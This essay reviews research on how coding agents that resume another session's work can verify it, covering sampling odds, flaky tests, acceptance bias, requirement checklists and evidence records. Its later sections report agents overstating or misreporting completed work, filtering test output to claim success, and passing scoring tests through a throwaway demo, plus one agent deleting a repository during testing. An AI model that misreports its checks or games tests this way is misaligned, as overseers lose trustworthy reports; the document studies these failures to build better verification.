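If a project has 45 features marked as passing, three of which are broken, and a session rechecks three at random, 11,480 of the 14,190 possible selections contain no broken feature. The chance of picking at least one is therefore about 19%. Over five sessions it rises to 1 − 0.809⁵, or about 65%, if the same three features stay broken and each session draws independently. There is a 35% chance that all five sessions build on the application without testing any of the broken features. Any particular broken feature has a 3 in 45 chance of being picked in each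 session, so it takes 15 sessions on average to come up.

Small samples do much better when the damage is widespread:

| Features rechecked, out of 45 | Chance if 3 are broken | Chance if 20 are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 44% |
| 2 | 13% | 70% |
| 3 | 19% | 84% |
| 10 | 54% | 99.9% |
| 28 | 95% | 100% |

If the login or the database stops working, many features fail together, so two or three tests will probably reveal the problem. If instead there are three faults that each break a single feature, the agent would have to recheck 28 of the 45 features, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

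The same number of checks also catches less as a project grows. If 200 features are marked as passing and three of them are broken, three random checks have a 4.5% chance of finding a broken one. If 14 were broken, as in the earlier illustration based on Advani's data, the chance would be about 20%.

These figures assume that the agent recognises a broken feature whenever it tests one. If it recognises only 80% of them, the chance of detection in the 45-feature example falls from 19% to 15% for one session, and from 65% to 57% over five sessions.

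### Which features to recheck

Anthropic's quickstart has the agent test core features, which may be the same few every time. The first session lists the most fundamental features at the top of the file, and an entry with a handful of test steps takes up about ten lines. The 50 lines that each new session reads therefore show only four or five features. Testing them repeatedly is a good way to detect a failure in something the whole application shares, but a fault confined to the thirtieth feature could go unnoticed indefinitely because the agent may never choose to test it.

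Random selection eventually reaches every feature, but at the slow rate just calculated. Swanson's template mixes the two approaches somewhat awkwardly. The agent is supposed to test core features, but its tool returns random ones, and it may not fetch the full list or search by category. It will probably test whatever the tool returns.

A third approach is to test the features whose code has changed. Wingware's *Tutorial* for the Wing code editor describes an agent that runs the full test suite once while the editor records which code each test uses. After an edit, the agent reruns only the tests that the edit could affect. A successor agent could do the same for every change since the last baseline it trusts.

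Choosing tests based on what code the last session changed can greatly improve the odds of finding a broken feature. Suppose that six of the 45 features depend on that code, and that two of the three broken features are among those six. Testing three of the six at random has an 80% chance of finding at least one broken feature, and testing all six is certain to find both. This would still miss the third broken feature, whose fault may come from an expired password or an altered database, neither of which appears as a change in the code.

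The three approaches miss different faults, so it makes sense to combine them. An agent could start each session by testing the core path, then the features whose code changed, then a few random ones from the rest. If any of these tests reveals a real fault, the agent should trust the other marks less and test more of the marked features.

Agents don't need to sample tests that are fast enough to run in full, and the *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo* retests every passing feature. Whether this is practical depends largely on the testing method. Slack's *Agentic Testing* compared agents that operated the company's messaging application directly with test scripts that an agent had written in advance. The agents took between 5 and 11 minutes per run on average, while the finished scripts took 32 seconds for one task and 45 seconds for a longer one. At 45 seconds each, 45 scripts would take about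 34 minutes in sequence, and less if some could run in parallel.

### Working features that fail the check

Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. When agents repeated two testing tasks in Slack's experiment, the failure rate depended on the method and the length of the task.

| Method | Replying in a thread (15–20 steps) | Searching (25–30 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with structured browser tools | 0% | about 12% |
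| Agent typing browser commands one at a time | about 12% | about 20% |
| Scripts written by an agent | about 8% | about 48% |

Slack attributes many of the failures in the second row to sign-in errors, page timing and unstable sessions. The scripts in the third row typically completed 70 to 80% of the task before failing on a final click or comparison. In both cases, a failed check was often weak evidence of whether the application worked.

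Frequent false alarms change how an agent should respond to a failure. If each working feature fails its check 12% of the time, a session that tests three of them has a 32% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.88³). In the 45-feature example, a false alarm would be more likely than picking a broken feature. An agent that followed the quickstart literally would respond to a false alarm by marking the working feature as failing and starting to repair it.

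The simplest protection is to repeat a failed check before changing the mark. If the agent requires two failures in a row and the failures are independent, the false alarm rate drops to 1.4% per feature, or about 4% for a session that tests three. An expired login would cause both attempts to fail, so the agent should also read the error message. Repetition can also hide real faults, because a bug that appears in half of all runs will cause two failures in a row only a quarter of the time. If the agent records every failure in its notes, including those that disappeared on the second attempt, later sessions can recognise a pattern.

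An agent may also test the same feature differently from one day to the next. Only about 20% of Slack's agent runs followed the same sequence of actions; some, for example, pressed Enter where others clicked a suggestion. If a feature passed yesterday and fails today, the fault may have been there already, on a route that yesterday's agent did not take. A reliable fixed script is therefore better for comparisons with a baseline, though an agent exploring freely is more likely to come across something the script doesn't cover.

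### Broken features that pass

A leftover server running old code can make a broken feature appear to work. The quickstart prompt's `init.sh` step is headed "START SERVERS (IF NOT RUNNING)", so an agent may leave such a server running. Restarting the server from the current commit avoids this problem, and the quickstart's security rules allow the agent to stop Node.js and a few other development processes.

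Data left over from earlier sessions can make a broken feature appear to work. One entry in Anthropic's feature list requires a new conversation to appear in the sidebar, and an agent that checks carelessly could mistake yesterday's conversation for the new one. Old data can also cause false alarms. Harness Guide's *Initializer + Coding Agent* includes an example sign-up test that puts the current time in the email address. With a fixed address, the test would work once and then fail in every later session because the account would already exist. After the first sign-up, the test tries the same address again and checks that the application rejects it.

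A more deceptive problem is mock data, invented values that a developer or agent puts in the code so that an unfinished feature has something to display. A page of plausible customer names can look complete in a screenshot even if the application has no working database. Swanson's template has the agent check for this by creating a record with distinctive text, such as "TEST_12345_VERIFY_ME". The agent confirms that this exact text appears, reloads the page to see whether it persists, then deletes the record and checks that it has disappeared everywhere.

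A record can survive a reload without being in the database, because the browser may have stored it locally or the server may be holding it in memory. Swanson treats survival as proof that the record is in the database, but the agent would need to restart the server and look again in a fresh browser profile to rule out both alternatives. The template also has the agent search the source code for words such as `mockData` and `placeholder`, which works only when the invented data has an obvious name. In a chat application, the agent can ask for the sum of two numbers it has just chosen, because a prepared reply is unlikely to contain the right answer.

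Harness Guide explains that an agent that misunderstands the specification will write unit tests with the same misunderstanding, so the tests can pass even when the code is wrong. Suppose the specification requires every account to have a unique email address, and the agent treats `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com` as different. Its test signs up twice with identical spelling and passes because the application refuses the second attempt. A user could still open two accounts by changing the capitalization of one letter.

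Harness Guide recommends end-to-end checks as an independent signal. These checks don't depend on how the code works internally, but if the agent that wrote the code also chose the steps and expected results, it may repeat its mistakes in the checks. Passing tests therefore cannot establish that the work meets the original request, and in one run from *SWE-Residual* all the visible tests passed. A separate evaluator agent may notice a mistake that the first agent repeated in its tests, though it can also misread the specification.

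### What the agent cannot see or hear

An agent's tools cannot detect some faults. Anthropic found that Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. In a later Anthropic harness experiment, agents built a music application whose sound they could not hear. Software can measure whether the output is silent or whether a note has the right pitch, but someone has to listen to judge whether the music sounds good. The notes should list whatever the agent could not check, so that the next agent does not assume a passing mark covers it.

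An agent that can see a screenshot may still misread it. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about images. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. An agent inspecting an interface needs the same abilities to notice a misplaced menu, a missing list item or a button that covers some text.

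The error rates do not carry over to software testing, because Kelly and colleagues used general images instead of application screenshots and selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Their comparisons between models are more useful. They gave each model four versions of every question and measured how often it would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, so the choice of model can make a large difference to checks by screenshot.

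More reasoning helped little with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision. Retrying is also of limited help because, averaged across the models and all question types, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

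Agents can avoid some of these errors by reading the page as text instead of relying on a screenshot. The structured browser tools in Slack's experiment return an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, headings and other elements on a page. A script can use this tree to count the messages in a conversation exactly. However, white text on a white background appears in the tree like any other text. To catch that problem, the agent has to look at the screenshot or compare the two colours in the page's style settings.

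## Checking inherited work against the original request

A requirement that no earlier session wrote down appears only in the original request, so the resuming agent has to reread the request and look for each requirement in the work it inherited. Comparing the notes with the files or rerunning finished features can't reveal such a requirement. Experiments from 2026 show that agents seldom check inherited work against the request on their own, even when the request is in their context.

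### Starting from work that another agent submitted

The main evidence comes from SWE-Residual, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. They ran three agents, based on DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, on tasks from two existing benchmarks: DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in code repositories, and Terminal-Bench, where the agent operates a whole machine through the command line. They kept only runs in which the agent declared the task complete but the hidden tests failed. Two people reviewed each candidate to exclude aimless attempts and tasks whose hidden tests did not match the request. After a final technical check, 198 saved states remained, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench.

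The DeepSWE states look finished. The median predecessor worked for 134 steps and 48 minutes. The median state had changes in nine files and passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, which would be all but two in a suite of 125. Just over half of the states failed only one to three tests.

Five other agents then received the original request and a saved state. They got no transcript, handoff notes or sign that an earlier attempt had failed, but any notes or tests the predecessor had written inside the repository remained. On DeepSWE, the inherited changes appeared as uncommitted edits. Each agent also attempted the same tasks from the clean version, with the same prompt, tools and budget.

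| Successor | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every agent did worse with the inherited work than without it, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench figures come from only 21 tasks, so each task accounts for almost five points. The ranking on DeepSWE also changed, with Gemini-3.8-Flash falling from first of the five agents without inherited work to third with it.

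Gemini-3.8-Flash also failed 75.4% of the time when it inherited work on DeepSWE tasks that it had solved from a clean start. Some of those failures are due to chance, because the model would not have solved every task again on a second clean attempt. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because they are based on all tasks under both conditions. They measure how much inheriting bad work hurts performance, but not how often agents inherit bad work, because every state in the benchmark was faulty.

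### Acceptance bias

Acceptance bias is the tendency to let inherited work replace the original request. Li and colleagues measured it on DeepSWE, where they could compare individual tests, lines and files.

| Successor | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing | Initially failing tests passed, clean start | Initially failing tests passed, inherited start | Inherited lines kept in failed runs |
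|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 87.3% | 23.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.8% | 88.4% | 27.5% | 97.2% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 88.2% | 77.6% | 14.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 58.9% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.0% | 72.8% | 39.1% | 86.4% |

From a clean start, each agent passed between 73% and 88% of the tests that the inherited code failed, so those tests were not too hard for the agents.

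Every agent inspected the inherited changes, with `git status`, `git diff` or by opening the modified files, and then worked within them. Any agent could have discarded them and restarted from the base commit, but none did. Four of the five also took fewer steps than they needed from a clean start.

Li and colleagues looked at files that the benchmark's reference solution changes but the predecessor did not. From a clean start, agents changed at least one such file in 40.5 to 47.9% of runs. With inherited work, they opened one in 37.6 to 64.0% of runs but changed one in only 6.7 to 15.0%. The clean runs show that a correct solution does not always need these files, but the large drop suggests that the predecessor's choice of files limited which files the successor would change.

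For three of the agents, runs that kept more of the inherited code than the agent's median succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often. This does not prove that keeping code causes failure. An agent has to change some lines to repair a defect, so keeping everything may simply mean that it found none.

One run by Gemini-3.8-Flash shows the pattern clearly. The task, one-dump, was to add an encryption package, and the inherited version failed 11 hidden tests. The agent inspected the changes and ran the package's own tests, which all passed. It submitted after 43 steps without editing any files and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changes `encryption/encryption.go`, which the predecessor had not changed. In its own clean run, Gemini-3.8-Flash changed that file and passed all 11 tests.

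In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol named the defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it, whereas Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most two of 30. GPT-6-Sol had the highest success rate with inherited work on both benchmarks, but it still lost 32.0 points on DeepSWE. The choice between repair and restart should take into account that a successor can recognise bad work and still fail to repair it.

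### Can an instruction prevent it?

Li and colleagues did not tell any successor agent to distrust the inherited work. Their results show that agents need some kind of check, but the study did not test one. KC and Budathoki told every successor to distrust the inherited work, so their experiment cannot show whether such a check works either.

The closest test is FixedBench, a benchmark introduced in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026). It consists of 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified for which the code already contains the correct fix. The agent should recognise this and leave the code alone. Across five models, agents made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases.

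Gloaguen and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the agent to start by trying to reproduce the bug. If the bug was gone, the agent was to say so and change nothing. Otherwise, it was to fix the bug. They tested this prompt on the correct code and on 150 tasks where a weaker model had left a faulty fix. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent left the code unchanged.

| Inherited code | Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
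|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (no change needed) | Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| | Check first | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Faulty (change needed) | Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| | Check first | 81.3% | 93.6% |

The check-first prompt made agents more likely to leave inherited code alone whether it was correct or faulty, which helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Even without that prompt, both models left faulty code alone more often than correct code. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but it provides no evidence that the agents could tell good inherited work from bad. With the faulty fix in place, Sonnet solved 8.7% of the tasks under the plain prompt and 6.0% under the check-first prompt, a difference within the margin of error. Starting from the original code, it solved 27.3% of the same tasks.

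The prompt's wording may explain part of this. It has the agent look for one reported symptom, and a faulty fix can remove that symptom while leaving other cases broken. It also mentions the option of changing nothing, which was the effective part. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug without mentioning that option, Sonnet's results on correct code barely changed and GPT-5.4 mini made more needless changes. A prompt that told agents to distrust inherited work might lead them to change more code, whether or not it was wrong.

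Telling agents in general terms to verify their work has a small and uneven effect. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told seven models to run their finished work through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects. When this instruction was in the system prompt, average success rose by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified. When it was in the user's message, average success rose by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench but fell by 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified. These agents were checking their own new work, so the effect on inherited work could differ.

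Two of their cases show that the result depends on how the agent follows the instruction. On one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had counted the rows in its output files but missed a requirement about the direction of the edges in a graph. With the instruction, it went back to that requirement, corrected the file and passed. On another task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare an additional test. This removed a deployment hook (a script that runs when someone pushes code), and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction. A successor should therefore run destructive tests on a copy.

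Agents correct more mistakes when they are told exactly what is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each in a fresh conversation on the code left by the previous one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. Once a hidden test had failed, agents got it to pass in a later session in only 14 to 33% of cases. When an outside message told them that verification had failed, they corrected between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one round. When the message also named the failing test, they corrected between a quarter and a half. Starting fresh on the same code without any message did not help.

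An agent that takes over a real project has no hidden tests to show what failed, so it has to write its own tests from the original request to get comparable information.

### Listing the requirements before reading the notes

This evidence suggests a check with five steps:

1. The successor reads the original request, along with any later messages that changed it, before it opens the notes, the feature list or the inherited code. It writes down each requirement with the words it comes from.
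2. For each requirement, it decides what it would observe if the requirement held, and what it would observe if it did not.
3. It then finds the code responsible for each requirement and runs the behavioural test from step 2.
4. It marks the requirement as met, missing, wrong or unclear.
5. Only now does it read the notes, and it investigates every requirement that they do not mention.

An agent can check inherited work against the original request only if that request was saved. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of sessions, each agent saw only its own session's request, so an agent that inherited a mistake could not look up what the earlier request had required. A harness can avoid this by storing the user's exact words in the repository. A summary or feature list is a poor substitute because the agent that wrote it may have left out the same requirement that is missing from the work.

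*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that works well for the first step. A model split descriptions of software features into requirements, each of which a program could break without breaking another. It had to copy every requirement from the description and could not infer any from the code. For example, "Users can sort and filter the list" becomes two requirements, since sorting can work while filtering fails.

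The best reason for working in this order comes from the same benchmark. Zhong and colleagues gave four coding agents a requirement, the repository and an existing implementation, and had them write checks that would accept every correct program and reject a faulty one. The agents did not know whether the implementation was correct and were told to treat the requirement as the standard, but they still tended to copy the implementation's behaviour into their checks. When the implementation broke the requirement, the share of tasks with reliable checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. A successor that writes its tests after reading its predecessor's code risks copying that code's errors into them.

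A written list of requirements also helps agents notice what is missing, which language models can do poorly. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On code changes from GitHub, the best model scored 40.0% on a measure that combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were right. When Fu and colleagues added foreign lines to the code instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2%. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved results by 35.7% on average. An empty cell beside a requirement works similarly by giving the agent something to notice.

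The models in that test, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are long superseded, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. But when Cuadron and Gupta tested ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, leaving part of the specification unimplemented was still one of four main causes of failure. For nine of the ten, the most common cause was breaking existing behaviour unrelated to the request. The list therefore also needs an entry requiring that everything that worked before still works.

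### An example with one missing requirement

Suppose a user of a note-taking program makes this request: "Add a command that exports my notes to a CSV file with title, date and text. Leave out archived notes unless I pass `--all`. Line breaks inside a note must survive. Never overwrite an existing file."

The predecessor wrote a feature list with entries for the columns, the archived notes and the line breaks. All three entries and six tests are marked as passing, and the progress notes read "export finished". If the successor starts from these files, every claim it checks will be true.

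If it starts from the request, it produces this table:

| Words in the request | Code found | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "title, date and text" | The header and row functions | Export two notes and read back the columns | Met |
| "Leave out archived notes unless I pass `--all`" | A filter in the export command | Export one archived and one active note, with and without the option | Met |
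| "Line breaks inside a note must survive" | A standard CSV library | Export a two-line note and read the file back | Met |
| "Never overwrite an existing file" | None | Put the word "keep" in a file, export to the same name and read the file again | Missing: the word is gone |

The six inherited tests could not have caught this, because each one exports to a new, empty temporary folder. The repair is small, and in Python, for instance, the program can open the file in a mode that raises an error if the file already exists.

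The successor still has to choose the right place to make the change. Suppose the export command shares its file-writing function with the program's autosave, which has to overwrite the previous save every few minutes. If the successor changes the shared function, all four export tests will pass, but autosave will stop working. After making the change, the successor should rerun the tests for the older features along with the four in the table.

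### How far the agent's own tests can be trusted

The fourth row of the table is easy to test because the request states exactly what must not happen. Agents often write tests that are too weak to catch such violations. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures this with 165 open-source applications and altered versions of them that each violate a single requirement. Even the strongest agent's test suites caught just over half of the altered versions. The suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the fault.

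*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) reports a similar gap across 5,086 requirements from eight projects. The agent configuration with the highest pass rate produced passing tests for 82.8% of the requirements, but its tests matched the fault detection of the developers' own tests for only 33.8%. Most of the weak tests were for requirements with an ambiguous set-up or no stated expected outcome. "Met" in the table therefore means only that the successor's test did not find a fault. If a requirement is too vague to test, the successor should mark it as unclear and ask the user, or record its interpretation.

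Tests can also be too strict. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study often tested for things the requirement did not demand, and so rejected correct programs. In the example, a test might fail because it expects the date column to come first, although the request doesn't specify an order. Before changing any code, the successor should compare the failed test with the words it copied from the request. This also guards against the needless edits seen in FixedBench.

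### Repair or restart

Once the successor has found a gap, it can repair the inherited work or go back to the version from before the work began. A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on what it knows. Let q be the chance that the inherited work is wrong, r the success rate when the agent continues from wrong work, and c its success rate from a clean start. If the agent never damages correct work, continuing succeeds with probability (1 − q) + q × r. Restarting is then the better choice when:

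q > (1 − c) ÷ (1 − r)

Based on the DeepSWE results, the threshold is about 35% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, 52% for GPT-6-Sol and 70% for Qwen-3.8-Flash. The 7 to 12% rate of false completion claims estimated from Advani's customer-service data would be well below all three, so restarting by default would waste good work. The true thresholds are probably somewhat lower, because agents sometimes damage correct code and because c comes from tasks that at least one predecessor had failed, which may be harder than average.

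A failed requirement test shows that the work is wrong, so q is 1 and restarting is better whenever c is greater than r. All five agents meet that condition with the values of r that Li and colleagues measured. But the successors in those measurements did not know what was wrong, and a successor with a failing test should have a better chance of repairing the work. Repair is the sensible choice for a single gap with an obvious place in the code, as in the export example. Restarting is more attractive when several requirements fail, the faults come from a basic design decision, or the successor cannot explain why a test fails.

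Repairs need a limit, as GPT-6-Sol's failures suggest. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents that work through the command line, found that continuing a repair rarely helps once it has run much longer than successful repairs usually do, and recommends that the agent reconsider its diagnosis at that point. A repair is finished only when every row of the table passes, not just the test that had failed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 20.9% of successful repairs to a single requirement still left another stated requirement unmet.

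Models are poor judges of when to restart a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting failed runs at the best moment would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. When a model chose the moment, expected success fell by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the newest judge models would also have restarted most of the successful runs they reviewed. Better data may not quickly show whether restarting is better than continuing, either. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compares the two on the same remaining budget, and none of its 103 comparisons was conclusive. A failed requirement test is a stronger reason to restart than an impression that the work has gone wrong.

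If the successor restarts, it has to decide how much of the old attempt to look at. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes an early experiment in which stronger models took over Terminal-Bench runs that GPT-4o mini had failed, continuing from the machine as it was left. The models did worse than on the normal benchmark when they inherited only the machine, worse again with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. Average success was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the normal benchmark, although part of that drop may come from using only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed. Those models have since been superseded, but Haiku's transcript also held back Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiment by Ganz and colleagues. Letting Haiku finish, discarding its work and running Opus from the beginning was still cheaper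 ($1.12 per task) than having Opus continue from that transcript.

An earlier run's code can be more useful than its reasoning, at least when the same model takes over. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to stop runs that seemed likely to fail. A fresh run then received the original task and a patch containing the stopped run's edits. The patch was not applied at first, and the prompt described it as unverified, so the new agent could inspect it, apply it or ignore it. With Qwen3.6-27B, this solved 71.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a restart without the patch and 66.6% with no interruption.

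Much of the benefit came from runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. Of the tasks that the original run would have solved, the restart failed on 27.5% without the patch and 8.8% with it. The other two models gained only about two percentage points each from the patch, and the method used more tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test the word "unverified" separately, so its contribution is unknown.

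With git, a successor can save the inherited work on a separate branch and rebuild from the clean commit in another worktree. It can then run the requirement tests on both versions. If the new version fails a test that the old one passed, the successor knows which part of the old code to read. Git won't undo the predecessor's changes to databases or installed software, or recall messages already sent.

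## Requiring evidence with every completion claim

If the notes contain only the word "done", a successor has little choice but to retest every finished feature, repeating checks that its predecessor may have run an hour earlier. A project can avoid much of this repetition by requiring agents to include an evidence record, which is stored proof of the check, with every completion claim they write. The successor then reads the proof and reruns only the checks whose evidence is missing, unconvincing or out of date. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, also recommends evidence to human supervisors, because reviewing it is faster than repeating the check and works for sessions that nobody watched.

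### What the record contains

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the authors' work at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, defines an evidence record with six parts: the claim, the artifact it concerns, the artifact's version, the verifier, the result and the time. For work that passes between sessions, it helps to split the result into the command, its exit code (the number a command returns when it ends, normally zero for success) and its output, and to add the environment.

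Suppose an agent has repaired the note-taking program from the earlier example, which used to overwrite existing files when exporting. A weak claim would be "Export fixed, tests pass." A good record of the same work looks like this:

| Field | Content | Use to the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Exporting to an existing file name leaves that file unchanged | Match the record to the words of the request |
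| Exact command | `pytest tests/test_export.py::test_keeps_existing_file` | Repeat the check without guessing |
| Exit code | 0 | Tell a pass from a failure |
| Output | "1 passed", with the full text in `evidence/export-04.txt` | Confirm that a test ran |
| Code version | Commit `4e1c9a7`, no uncommitted edits | List what has changed since |
| Environment | Python 3.13 on Linux, packages from the lock file | Notice differences on its own machine |
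| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:20 UTC | Judge things that git does not track |
| Author | Session 12; the harness captured the output | Decide how far to trust the record |

For a visual feature, a screenshot replaces the text output.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that completion reports also state what remains unchecked. In one of its cases, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A faithful report would have given the mock test's result and said that start-up in the real application was still unchecked.

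Some claims also need a record from before the work began. In a session from *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), an agent had to show that it had not changed a user's notes file. It could supply the file's final hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, but nobody had recorded the hash at the start, so the agent admitted that it could not make an honest comparison.

### What the next session does with it

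The successor first opens the record and the output file it points to. If either is missing, the claim has no evidence, even if the feature list marks the item as passing.

The agent then decides whether the result supports the claim as worded, which takes judgement. Pang and colleagues treat a local test, a successful build, an accepted deployment request and a healthy running service as evidence for different claims. For example, a deployment service can accept a request while users are still getting the old version.

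Last, the successor checks whether the evidence is out of date. Under Pang and colleagues' strict rule, evidence for one revision of the code cannot support a claim about another, even on the same branch. In one case at MewDesign, a new commit arrived after a change had been tested and approved, and the workflow blocked reuse of the old test results. *RegenHarness* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots, with software that rejects evidence from an obsolete version of the task's state.

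The strict rule needs an exception for progress notes. A file cannot contain the hash of the commit that includes it, so committing an evidence record creates a newer version and would make the record expire at once. The comparison therefore has to ignore changes to the notes and records, or the harness has to store the records outside the repository.

A looser rule, under which evidence expires when something the test depends on changes, is more practical at session start. A test depends on the code it runs, its own code, its data, the configuration, the package versions and the database schema. `git diff --name-only 4e1c9a7 HEAD` lists the files that have changed since the recorded commit, and the successor compares them with the files the test uses. Those can be found by recording which code each test uses, as the Wing editor does. Every record would normally expire if the package lock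 file changed.

Checks that rely on an outside service also need a time limit. If the successor can't tell whether a change matters, it should treat the evidence as expired. The looser rule can still miss a hidden dependency, such as a machine setting the program reads, so the strict rule is safer before a release or anything involving payments.

### An example with 40 completed items

Suppose a successor inherits 40 items marked as complete. Twelve have evidence for the current version, 20 have evidence from older versions, and eight have none. Six of the 20 older tests use the login code, which has changed since they ran.

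| Evidence | Items | Accept | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the current version | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Older, nothing relevant has changed | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Older, affected by later changes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 14 |

The successor reruns 14 checks, compared with 28 under the strict rule and 40 with no records. At 45 seconds each, the time Slack measured for its longer test script, 14 checks take about 10 minutes and 40 take half an hour.

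Fourteen is a minimum, because the successor may open one of the 26 other records and find that it does not support its claim, which adds that item to the eight without evidence. The successor should also run the usual smoke test and repeat a few of the 26 checks at random. If one fails although nothing relevant seems to have changed, the successor should suspect an error in the record or the list of dependencies and rerun more of the 26 checks.

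### How often agents misreport their checks

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports that agents wrote for developers in real sessions. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what those records supported. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

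Most of these problems probably don't involve invented results. The same study classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, and 12 (3.5%) credited work or results to the wrong version. The sample leaves out errors that no user noticed, and a misreported test result may be harder to notice than a broken feature.

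One of the misreported checks shows why the record needs the exact command. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code style, but filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". The remaining line ended "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean." Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find one. A successor that saw the filter in the command would know that it had removed any error messages. Filters can also hide a failing exit code. If an agent runs `pytest | tail -5`, the shell by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even when tests fail.

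Blatant false reports are less common in small controlled tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed 13 overclaims in an experiment with four coding agents. In one of these overclaims, the agent reported that its single test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests.

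False completion claims can hide serious faults. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The evidence for a review could be a list of the files and lines the agent read, taken from the tool log.

These results suggest that the successor will find more problems by checking whether the evidence supports the claim than by looking for forgeries. They do not show how much an evidence rule helps. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* presents its recommendations as proposals that still need testing.

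### Genuine results that mislead

Even accurate evidence can support the wrong claim. In *Building to the Test* (2026), developers asked agents for a software library. When agents could run the scoring tests, they passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, leaving the library unused or missing. A record of those tests would be correct in every field. A successor can check whether the tests depend on the library by replacing it with code that does nothing and rerunning them. If the tests still pass, they provide no evidence about the library.

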